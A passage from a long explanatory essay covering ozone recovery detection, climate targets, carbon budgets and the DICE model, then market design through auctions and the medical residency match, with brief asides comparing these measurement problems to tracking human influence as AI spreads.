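| Recovery | +0.1% | 21 | 31 |

Recovery is slower because CFCs take decades to leave the air. With *φ* = 0.5, a recovery that began in 2000 would not become detectable until about 2031. These values are illustrative, but they are consistent with the evidence so far. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the tenth in a series that international experts write for the treaty's members, reports low confidence in the limited evidence that total ozone had recovered outside the Antarctic.

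If a station changes instruments halfway through a record and nobody can compare the old one with the new, the standard error of the trend roughly doubles, and the time needed to detect the trend rises from 31 years to about 49. Researchers tracking a slow decline in people's influence over their institutions would face the same statistical problem, and AI may change those institutions in much less than 31 years.

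### The fingerprint of recovery

Ozone losses were larger over Antarctica, so a recovery should be easier to see there, but a run of warm winters could also raise ozone. Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues separated the causes in *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone* (2025) by looking at when in the year and at what height ozone had changed. Falling chlorine should raise ozone most at certain heights in early spring, while a change in the winds would leave a different pattern. They used climate models to calculate the expected pattern, or "fingerprint", and compared it with satellite measurements from 2005 onwards. By 2018 the observed pattern matched the fingerprint more closely than natural variation would explain, at 95% confidence.

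The researchers had to estimate natural variation from models because they could not observe an Earth where CFCs kept rising. But unlike World3's users, they did not have to infer the main reaction rates from the history they were trying to explain.

The last two years show how misleading a single season can be. NOAA and NASA ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), published by WMO, the UN's meteorological agency. WMO's September 2026 bulletin (WMO, 2026) put the greatest ozone shortfall of 2025 at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. In 2026 the hole was a third larger than the year before, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, and ranked seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference mainly to an unusually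 large polar vortex. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level.

The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Scientists have since completed the executive summary of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026. Some of the recovery will come from carbon dioxide rather than the treaty, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone there. In the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, models simulate a small recovery, but NOAA says observations do not show it.

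Total ozone is also an imperfect indicator of what people wanted to protect, their skin and eyes. According to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando*, the yearly dose of ultraviolet light in Europe has risen by up to 20% since 1995, with about four-fifths of the increase due to reduced cloud cover. Even if the treaty succeeded completely, people in some places could still burn more easily than their parents did.

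### The unexpected CFC-11

Governments report their own production of CFCs, and by 2010 they were reporting almost none. Scientists can check this total against the air. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere rises with emissions and falls as sunlight destroys it, so

emissions = yearly change in the amount + amount / lifetime.

The air holds about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11. Its lifetime is 52 years, so about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the amount in the air falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, the world must have emitted about 55,000 tonnes, mostly from old foam and refrigerators. If it falls by 30,000 tonnes, emissions must have been about 70,000 tonnes.

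In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed and that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Old equipment could not easily explain the increase, so they suspected new production. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of the gas when the wind blew from eastern China. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues ran weather models backwards from those bursts to trace an increase of about 7,000 tonnes in annual emissions, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Journalists and an environmental group had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

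The Soviet ministries that resisted OGAS could hide their mistakes because they controlled their own figures, whereas a factory that makes CFC-11 has no control over the readings at a Korean station. The scientists could trace these emissions because two stations happened to be downwind, but many other industrial regions have no station nearby. NOAA reports that the scientists found the source of at least half of the unexpected emissions but cannot tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

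### Feedstock leaks and fewer stations

A larger problem has emerged from the treaty's exemption for feedstocks, the ozone-depleting substances that companies use as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this use because they assumed that only 0.5% of production would leak and that production would decline. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical emissions at 3.6% of production. Down To Earth reports that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If the average rates held for every chemical, emissions would be about 19 times (7.2 × 2.63) what a 0.5% leak would have produced at 2000 production levels. Reimann and colleagues estimate that leaks at the present rate could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11).

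Governments could close the exemption, and they know about the leaks because scientists kept measuring after the main problem seemed solved. But WMO warned in September 2026 that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery as the monitoring network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Several satellite instruments that measure ozone-related gases at different heights, including the one used in the 2025 fingerprint study, were already near retirement in 2022. Without replacements, scientists could still see that ozone had fallen somewhere but would have much more trouble explaining why.

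## Climate targets and integrated assessment models since the 1970s

CFCs warm the planet as well as damaging the ozone layer, but most global warming comes from carbon dioxide, which people release by burning coal, oil and gas. In 1992, five years after the Montreal Protocol, governments signed a climate convention that committed them to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The convention did not define "dangerous". Researchers and officials gradually turned the phrase into a temperature limit, and then into a limit on total carbon dioxide emissions. Governments have accepted the temperature limit, but emissions remain close to their record high.

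### How 2°C became the limit

The figure predates the convention. In the mid-1970s William Nordhaus, then a young Yale economist, spent a year at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, where he shared an office with the climatologist Allan Murphy. Nordhaus told IIASA in a 2019 interview that Murphy asked whether he knew about climate change, and he answered "a little bit, not much". He then added greenhouse gases and the carbon cycle to an energy model he had built, and published the work as *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus, 1975).

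In that paper and another in 1977, Nordhaus pointed out that the climate was already near the top of its natural range, so another 2 or 3°C would make the world warmer than at any time in several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), a history of the target, describes this as a side point in the papers. It was a factual claim about past climates and did not imply that 1.9°C would be harmless or 2.1°C disastrous. Nordhaus measured warming from 1970s temperatures, whereas later policies measure it from pre-industrial times, when the world was a few tenths of a degree cooler.

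In 1990 a team at the Stockholm Environment Institute considered several ways to define a limit on climate change, including sea level and carbon dioxide concentration. It suggested limiting warming to 2°C, but warned that anything above 1°C might cause rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems. The same evidence could have supported either limit, depending on how much risk people would accept.

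The European Union's environment ministers made the choice in June 1996. According to Climática's *1.5 and 2°C*, they agreed that warming should not exceed 2°C and that "therefore" carbon dioxide should stay below 550 parts per million. The second figure looks like a deduction from the first, but it depends on how strongly the climate responds. If each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by *S* degrees, then

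warming = *S* × log₂(concentration / 280),

where 280 parts per million is the pre-industrial level. The best estimate of *S* at the time was about 2.5°C, and it is now about 3°C. At 550 parts per million, these values give 2.4°C and 2.9°C. With *S* = 3, staying below 2°C requires a concentration below about 444, which is not far above today's level of roughly 430.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited industrial countries' emissions without mentioning 2°C. American diplomats reportedly had the figure removed from a draft G8 statement some years later. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord recognised the 2°C goal, and the 2010 Cancun Agreements committed governments to it. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, a limit that small island states had demanded because of rising seas.

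The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, compares the risks at different levels of warming but has never declared a particular level dangerous. In 2018 it estimated that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. Whether preventing the extra loss is worth the cost is a value judgement. Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, compares the temperature target to a speed limit, which authorities set at a round number even though the danger varies from road to road.

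In *2°C*, Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) call the temperature target a "boundary object", meaning something that different groups can use together while each understands it somewhat differently. This may encourage researchers who want to measure people's influence over their institutions, because a field can agree on a threshold without proving that it is the right one. But climate negotiators already had an established temperature scale on which to choose their threshold.

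### From a temperature to a carbon budget

A government cannot tell directly from a temperature limit how much coal its power stations may burn. Around 2009, several groups of climate scientists found that warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted and hardly depends on when they emitted it.

Warming is roughly proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, partly by coincidence. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the last, because carbon dioxide already absorbs most of the radiation at some wavelengths. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and forests take up a smaller share of each tonne and the deep ocean absorbs less heat, which roughly offsets this effect. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

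The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, defines the *remaining carbon budget* as the carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping within a given temperature limit. In simplified form,

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other causes) / warming per tonne.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, which leaves 0.13°C before the 1.5°C limit. If carbon dioxide caused all of the remaining warming, at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the budget would be about 290 billion tonnes. *Three years of carbon budget left* (National Sustainability News) reports that the study's estimate was only 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. Much of the difference is due to other greenhouse gases and to cleaner air, since some air pollution cools the planet by reflecting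 sunlight.

The latest Global Carbon Budget, the Global Carbon Project's annual report, came out on 10 November 2026. It gives a remaining budget of 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and expects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026). So at the present rate the budget would last

150 / 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years.

If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, the total would be half as large for the same number of years, so countries would have about seven years to finish. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, an article on the previous edition from Australia's national science agency, also gives budgets for higher limits. Subtracting this year's emissions from those gives the last two rows below:

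| Limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Years at present rate | Years for a straight fall to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1.7°C | 482 | 11 | 22 |
| 2°C | 1,012 | 23 | 47 |

The 1.5°C row is much less certain than it looks, because an error of 0.1°C in the estimate of warming so far would change the budget by about 200 billion tonnes, more than the entire remaining budget. These budgets also give only even odds of staying within the limit. Better odds require a smaller budget, and science cannot determine which odds are good enough.

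### How DICE works

Nordhaus wanted to calculate how much warming to prevent, rather than take a temperature limit as given, as a carbon budget does. To do this, he would compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. In *Thinking About Carbon Dioxide* (1980), he wrote that nobody had yet weighed the scientific and economic evidence together to guide policy. A model that combines the two is called an *integrated assessment model*. In *To Slow or Not to Slow* (1991), he condensed existing models into a few equations, and in 1992 he introduced DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy.

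DICE starts with the world's economic output, which depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*:

output = *A* × *K*<sup>0.3</sup> × *L*<sup>0.7</sup>.

Production causes emissions. If *σ* is the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output without any climate policy, and *μ* is the fraction of it that policy prevents, then

emissions = *σ* × (1 − *μ*) × output.

Emissions raise the temperature. DICE calculates this by moving carbon and heat between the air and the oceans, but the near-linear relation above gives similar results. Warming of *T* degrees then destroys a share of output. In the 2016 version of the model, this *damage function* was

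share of output lost = 0.00236 × *T*²,

which is 2.1% at 3°C. People consume or invest what remains after damages and the cost of cutting emissions. Their investment determines next year's capital, and the loop begins again.

The model adds up people's welfare over several centuries, giving less weight to later years, and searches for the values of *μ* and investment that maximize the total. It keeps raising *μ* until preventing one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne would do. That damage, added up over all future years and converted to today's value, is the *social cost of carbon*.

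Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and has warmed by 1.4°C. Another billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would add 0.00045°C, which raises the share of output lost by 2 × 0.00236 × 1.4 × 0.00045, or about 0.0003%. That is roughly $300 million a year, or 30 cents a year for each tonne. If the world later reaches 3°C and produces three times as much, the same tonne would do about $1.90 of damage a year. Because the warming lasts for centuries, the total depends heavily on how much weight economists give to distant years.

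*Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model* (Fiddaman, 1995) compared DICE with system dynamics, the method behind World3. DICE has a feedback loop in which climate damage reduces output. But population growth and improvements in emissions-cutting technology are set outside the model, so no policy in DICE can make clean technology develop faster. People in DICE also make the best possible decisions, whereas a simulation can include the rules people actually follow.

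### Discounting and the Stern–Nordhaus dispute

Economists convert future damage to its value today with a discount rate *r*. Damage of $100 in a century is worth $100/(1 + *r*)<sup>100</sup> now. They often choose *r* with a rule named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less only because they live later, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if *η* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. So even someone who gives every generation equal weight would discount the future if future people will be richer.

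In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate policy for the British government, which recommended large and early cuts. Its main difference from early versions of DICE was *ρ*:

| | *ρ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today of $100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $24.90 |
| Early DICE | 3% | 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% | $1.48 |

Stern's discount rate justifies spending almost 17 times as much now as Nordhaus's does to prevent the same damage a century from now. Nordhaus later lowered *ρ* and raised *η*, which kept his rate near 4%. When he put Stern's values into DICE, the optimal carbon price rose roughly tenfold, so he and Stern disagreed much more about discounting than about the climate.

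Stern argued that a person's date of birth has no moral importance. He set *ρ* above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, which at 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century. Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people actually require on their investments. If other investments earn more than cutting emissions does, a society could make those investments and leave its descendants richer. Stern's defenders answered that nobody has set up a fund to compensate people in 2126, and that interest rates reflect what today's savers want for themselves. Critics of Stern noted that his values, applied consistently, would require people to save far more than any country does.

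Uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use one closer to the lower figure. If each rate in the table is equally likely to be right, the expected value today of $100 in a century is the average of $24.90 and $1.48, or about $13. That corresponds to a discount rate of about 2%, which is lower than the 2.85% average of the two rates. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in 1998 that the appropriate rate gets closer to the lowest possible one as the period gets longer. In a survey of about 200 economists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the median recommended rate was also 2%.

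### Pindyck's criticism and the replies

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2013 that integrated assessment models were "close to useless" for analysing policy. In his view, their builders could get almost any result by choosing the discount rate, and their damage functions had no basis in theory or data. Weitzman had already shown how much the damage function matters by adding a term that is tiny at low temperatures and grows very fast at high ones:

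| Warming | DICE (2016 version) | With Weitzman's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% of output lost | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 50% |

The two functions nearly agree at temperatures close to today's, so current data cannot show which is better. World3 had the same problem because its scenarios differed little until they reached a limit. Economists have tried to estimate damage by measuring how hot years affect output, but a few bad figures can distort the results. In December 2025, the journal *Nature* retracted a widely used 2024 estimate after critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had greatly inflated it.

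Modellers replied that governments have to decide on emissions anyway, and that a model at least makes the assumptions visible so that others can change them. Nordhaus and his colleagues have revised DICE's damage estimate upwards, to 3.1% of output at 3°C of warming in the 2023 version. Pindyck himself supports a carbon tax and would base its size on experts' opinions about the chance of a catastrophe. But those experts would have to judge output in a world 6°C warmer, and they have no more data on it than the modellers do.

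These replies are a reasonable defence of DICE as a tool for working out what assumptions imply, but they do not justify relying on a single value for the social cost of carbon.

### Carbon removal in the scenarios

Larger integrated assessment models represent power stations, farms and transport in detail. Researchers usually set a temperature limit and use the models to find the cheapest way to stay within it. The IPCC's 2014 report included 116 scenarios from these models that were likely to keep warming below 2°C. In about 100 of them, the world would be removing more carbon dioxide from the air than it emitted by later in the century. Many relied on burning crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, a technique that hardly anyone had used on a large scale. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called this a gamble in 2016, because if the technology failed, people could not undo the damage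 from having cut emissions too little.

Discounting partly explains why the models relied on removal. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $300 in 60 years. At a discount rate of 5%, which is common in these models, that cost equals only $16 today, so the model selects it over an emissions cut that costs $50 now. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found in 2019 that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% more than halved the amount by which emissions temporarily exceeded the carbon budget.

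Modellers answered, as World3's makers had, that they used scenarios to explore what a target would require, not to recommend a course of action. They added that governments had asked for strict targets after delaying action, which left few options without removal. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a scenario that stayed within 1.5°C without burying carbon dioxide. It assumed that global energy use would fall by about 40% by 2050, so critics of removal also have to defend demanding assumptions.

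The UN Environment Programme now estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 this century. The German news agency report *ROUNDUP: Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) quotes the geographer Julia Pongratz as saying that new removal methods offset only 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions in a year. That is about 2 million tonnes. Planting forests removes far more, but fires can release that carbon again.

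### The social cost of carbon in American policy

American agencies have used the social cost of carbon for more than two decades to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. The Obama administration put it at $42 a tonne, the first Trump administration at less than $5 and the Biden administration at $190, according to Telegraph India's *Carbon ostrich of climate change economics*. The Trump figure was low mainly because officials counted only damage inside the United States and used higher discount rates. Biden's Environmental Protection Agency used newer estimates of damage and a discount rate of 2%.

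Suppose a rule would prevent 100 million tonnes of emissions and cost industry $5 billion. If each tonne avoided is valued at $190, the benefits are $19 billion and the rule easily passes a cost-benefit test. At $42 a tonne, the benefits are $4.2 billion and it narrowly fails. At $5, the benefits are only $500 million.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that disbanded the group of officials who set the government's social cost of carbon, as ProPublica's *Trump Order Shifts the Financial Burden of Climate Change Onto Individuals* describes. On 5 May a White House memo told agencies to stop counting the economic damage from climate change unless the law "plainly required" it. Jeffrey Clark, who wrote the memo, argued that the calculation contained too many uncertainties. Although the uncertainties are real, leaving the damage out has the same effect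 as setting it at zero, which hardly any estimate supports. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a similar omission from fuel economy rules because the value was "certainly not zero".

In September 2026 the EPA repealed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and proposed to remove all its remaining greenhouse gas standards for them, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026). The agency said the repeal would save the industry more than $300 billion. Scripps News' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* cites an Associated Press estimate that the environmental rules the EPA was targeting could save $275 billion and 30,000 lives a year. The two figures are not directly comparable because the Associated Press estimate covers more rules, and much of the health benefit comes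 from reducing other pollution.

### Emissions and temperature in 2026

From January to September 2026, the world was 1.47°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, according to The Straits Times' *This year set to be one of four hottest on record* (2026). The year will almost certainly be the second, after 2024, to exceed 1.5°C. The Paris limit refers to averages over decades, so this does not yet break it. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, has contributed to the heat, but human-caused warming alone will probably pass 1.5°C around 2030.

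Fossil carbon dioxide emissions should fall by 0.4% this year, partly because the war in Iran made oil scarce and expensive. Total carbon dioxide emissions will still rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of peat fires and damage to forests in southeast Asia.

The UN Environment Programme's October report concludes that the world can no longer avoid warming that exceeds 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the report projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges. In the report's best scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but countries have pledged cuts of 11–15%.

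Some of the changes since last year come from how analysts calculate the figures. After the United States left the Paris Agreement, analysts replaced its pledge with its current policies in their calculations. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* lists this as one reason for the worse outlook, along with upward revisions to past emissions. The same change made the gap between pledges and policies look smaller, although countries had done little overall to close it.

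### A target without a matching lever

On the five questions, climate policy has an agreed quantity, a causal model that is strong for temperature and weaker for economic damage, and a continuous supply of new data. Its main weakness is the lever, which in DICE is *μ*, a single number for the whole world. An imaginary planner sets *μ* at the best level, but no real authority can set it. Economists widely recommend a carbon price as a substitute, but each government decides whether to adopt one, and each country pays for its own cuts while most of the benefit goes to other countries. If a tonne of emissions does $190 of damage worldwide and a country suffers a tenth of it, that country gains only $19 by preventing the tonne.

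The Montreal negotiators could focus on a few chemical companies that were able to sell substitutes. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from power stations, cars, steelworks and cleared forests in every country, and the alternatives to many of these were more expensive for a long time.

Cheaper technology has sometimes achieved climate targets without the policies meant to achieve them. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan aimed to cut power plant emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. Legal challenges kept it from ever taking effect, but the United States reached the goal years early as gas and renewable energy replaced coal. Many integrated assessment models had underestimated one of the most important changes, the rapid fall in the price of solar power.

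Governments worried about gradual disempowerment would face a similar conflict of incentives. A country that kept people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply would bear the cost itself and might lose business to countries that used AI instead. A reliable measure of human influence would help it see whether people were losing influence, but would not remove that cost.

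## Market design since the 1990s

Climate models that assume a single planner leave out the conflicting interests of real governments. Economists who work on such conflicts, in the field of mechanism design, choose rules under which self-interested people who know things the rule-maker does not will produce a stated outcome. Since the 1990s they have applied the theory, under the name market design, to build working institutions that place doctors in hospitals, sell radio frequencies and arrange kidney transplants.

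### Incentive compatibility

If a government wants to give a radio licence to the company that values it most, it can't rely on asking the companies, because they will all exaggerate. If it sells the licence to the highest bidder at the price bid, companies will bid less than the licence is worth to them, and the one that values it most may bid too low and lose. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a *second-price auction*, in which the bidder with the highest sealed bid wins but pays the second-highest bid.

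If the licence is worth $100 million to a company, its profit in millions of dollars depends on its own bid and on the highest rival bid:

| Highest rival bid | Company bids 80 | Company bids 100 | Company bids 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest bid of 100 does at least as well as the others in every row. The company's bid determines only whether it wins, because its rivals' bids set the price. A bid of 100 wins whenever the price is below 100 and loses whenever the price is above 100, which is what the company wants.

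A set of rules is *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by telling the truth when the others do. It is *strategy-proof*, a stronger property, if telling the truth is best whatever the others do. The second-price auction is strategy-proof.

The *revelation principle* lets theorists concentrate on institutions that ask people for the truth, even though most do not. It holds that if self-interested behaviour leads to an outcome under any set of rules, some incentive-compatible set, under which people do best to tell the truth, leads to the same outcome. If two companies bid in an auction where the winner pays its bid, and each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each does best to bid half its value. The auctioneer could instead ask each company for its value and enter a bid of half the answer. A company with a value of 80 would then report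 80, because a lie would produce a bid other than the 40 it wants. Theorists can therefore show that no rules achieve a goal by showing that no incentive-compatible rules do.

### Results that force a choice among goals

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one person decide. Voters respond to this problem when they abandon a minor party for the less bad of two major ones. Designers can avoid it only where they can assume something about people's preferences, such as that every bidder prefers to pay less.

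In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for trade between one buyer and one seller. When neither side can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile, no rule can secure every worthwhile trade while keeping participation voluntary, reports honest and the budget balanced. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $40 and the buyer would pay up to $60. A rule in the spirit of Vickrey's would charge the buyer the $40 reported by the seller and pay the seller the $60 reported by the buyer. Both would then report honestly, but somebody would have to supply the missing $20. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, which loses about 16% of the possible gains.

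### Deferred acceptance

Some markets cannot rely on prices, because each side cares whom it deals with. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley studied how to pair two groups whose members rank one another. They called a matching *stable* if nobody has a partner they find unacceptable and no two people prefer each other to their assigned partners. Two people who do prefer each other are a *blocking pair*, since they have reason to ignore the matching and make their own arrangement.

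Take three students and three hospitals with one post each:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Harbour | Central | Lakeside |
| Farid | Harbour | Lakeside | Central |
| Grace | Central | Harbour | Lakeside |
| Central | Farid | Eva | Grace |
| Harbour | Grace | Farid | Eva |
| Lakeside | Eva | Farid | Grace |

In Gale and Shapley's *deferred acceptance algorithm*, each student applies to their first-choice hospital. Each hospital provisionally holds its best application and rejects the rest. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and a hospital that receives a better application can reject the one it was holding.

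| Round | New applications | Rejected | Held at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eva and Farid to Harbour, Grace to Central | Eva | Farid at Harbour, Grace at Central |
| 2 | Eva to Central | Grace | Farid at Harbour, Eva at Central |
| 3 | Grace to Harbour | Farid | Grace at Harbour, Eva at Central |
| 4 | Farid to Lakeside | Nobody | Grace at Harbour, Eva at Central, Farid at Lakeside |

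The result is always stable. If Farid prefers Harbour to his own post, he must already have applied there and lost to someone Harbour preferred. Since then, Harbour can only have replaced that person with someone it preferred even more.

Stability can keep students out of schools they prefer. Eva and Grace could have their first choices, Harbour and Central, while Farid stayed at Lakeside. No student would be worse off, but Farid and Harbour would then be a blocking pair.

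The result also depends on which side applies. If the hospitals make the offers instead, each gets its first choice immediately. Eva ends up at Lakeside and Farid at Central, each student's third choice. Eva could do better by leaving Lakeside off her list. Lakeside would then make Farid an offer, Farid would give up Central to accept it, and Central would make Eva an offer. When students apply, no student can gain by lying about their preferences, but a hospital sometimes can. The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no algorithm can always produce a stable matching and also make honesty the best strategy for everyone.

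### The medical match

American medical graduates start work as residents, formerly called interns, in hospitals that compete for the best of them. Around 1900, students looked for these jobs as they graduated. Roth recounts in *Interview with Alvin Roth* (Clement 2015) that hospitals were filling posts by the Christmas before graduation in 1930, and two years before graduation by 1940, when neither side knew much about the other. Medical schools stopped the race to hire earlier in 1945 by withholding transcripts and references until an agreed date. Students with an offer from their third choice then waited until the last minute to reply, in case their second choice called. Hospitals shortened the deadlines, and eventually some demanded an answer on the phone.

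In the early 1950s the medical profession set up a voluntary clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which collected ranked lists from new doctors and hospitals. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) reports that it filled over 95% of posts into the 1970s. Its algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers, so doctors had found the method by trial and error about ten years before Gale and Shapley published it.

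British regions tried several algorithms, which gave Roth a rough test of whether stability matters. Edinburgh and Cardiff used stable algorithms and kept them. Newcastle multiplied the two sides' rankings of each other and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A hospital could therefore get its fifteenth choice, who had ranked it first (a product of 15), ahead of its fourth choice, who had ranked it fourth (16). Newcastle abandoned this scheme, and Birmingham and Sheffield abandoned similar ones. Two unstable schemes survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, but each served the graduates of a single medical school.

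The regions differed in other ways too, so Roth and John Kagel compared the Edinburgh and Newcastle algorithms in a laboratory. Six people played firms and six played workers, and they lost $1 or $2 each if they matched early. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, Kagel and Roth introduced one of the two algorithms. Over the next fifteen rounds, early matching fell under Edinburgh's algorithm but not under Newcastle's. Because only the algorithm differed between the groups, this is better evidence than the regional history, although a twelve-person game for a few dollars is very different from a national labour market.

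### Couples and the redesign

By the 1970s many medical students were marrying classmates and wanted two jobs in the same city. At first the clearinghouse placed one "leading" partner and then looked for a job nearby for the other. A couple might get one good job and one bad one in Boston even though two hospitals in New York would have hired them. Many couples found jobs outside the clearinghouse until it let them rank pairs of jobs.

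The theory also fails when couples look for posts together. If a hospital drops one partner, the other may have to leave a post at a second hospital, which has already turned someone else away from it. Going down each list once is then no longer enough to find a stable matching, and in some cases none exists.

In the mid-1990s, student groups complained that the algorithm favoured hospitals and that applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. The board hired Roth in 1995 to design a new one. With Elliott Peranson, he built an algorithm in which applicants apply to hospitals, single applicants enter before couples, and the program goes back to repair instabilities as they arise. No theorem guaranteed that it would work, so they tested it on preference lists from past years, and it found a stable matching every time.

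The same tests showed that students were right about the bias in theory but that it hardly mattered in practice. Of more than 20,000 applicants a year, about 20 would have got a different job if applicants had applied instead of receiving offers. The likely reason is that most applicants interview at fewer than 15 programmes. Simulations suggested that when lists are short in a large market, few people have more than one possible stable match. Hospitals therefore had little to lose from the new design. The board adopted it in May 1997 and used it from 1998, and it soon matched over 20,000 doctors a year.

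The match has since roughly doubled in size. NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 48,050 applicants submitted lists for 44,344 positions and that the match filled 93.5% of them. The 1,258 couples had a match rate of 93%. About a fifth of applicants still got no first-year position, since an algorithm cannot create positions or change hospitals' preferences.

### Spectrum auctions

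The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave away radio licences through hearings and later lotteries, both slow and wasteful, until Congress ordered it in 1993 to hold auctions. Auctions abroad showed how much the details of the rules mattered. In a second-price auction in New Zealand, one firm bid NZ$100,000 but paid only the second-highest bid, NZ$6, which embarrassed the government. In Australia, a winner could withdraw its bid, and the licence would go to the next-highest bidder. One newcomer placed the several highest bids itself, then withdrew them one after another until it had bought two licences at much lower prices.

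The main theoretical difficulty resembled the one with couples. Suppose two neighbouring licences are worth $100 million each to a company that gets both, but only $50 million each on their own. If the company bids $90 million for each and wins only one, it loses $40 million. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, who were advising telephone companies, proposed selling all the licences at once in rounds of rising bids, with no sale final until bidding had stopped on every licence. A company could then watch the prices of both licences and drop out of the bidding for both if they rose too high. Milgrom and Wilson added an activity rule that took away the right to bid heavily later from companies that stopped bidding, so that no company could wait and learn from the others' bids.

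The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten licences for $617 million in 47 rounds, according to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*. Some bidders soon exploited the rules by using the last three digits of their bids to identify licences they were threatening to contest, so the FCC restricted bids to preset amounts. In 1996 winners promised about $10 billion for another set of licences under generous instalment plans, and the major bidders went bankrupt.

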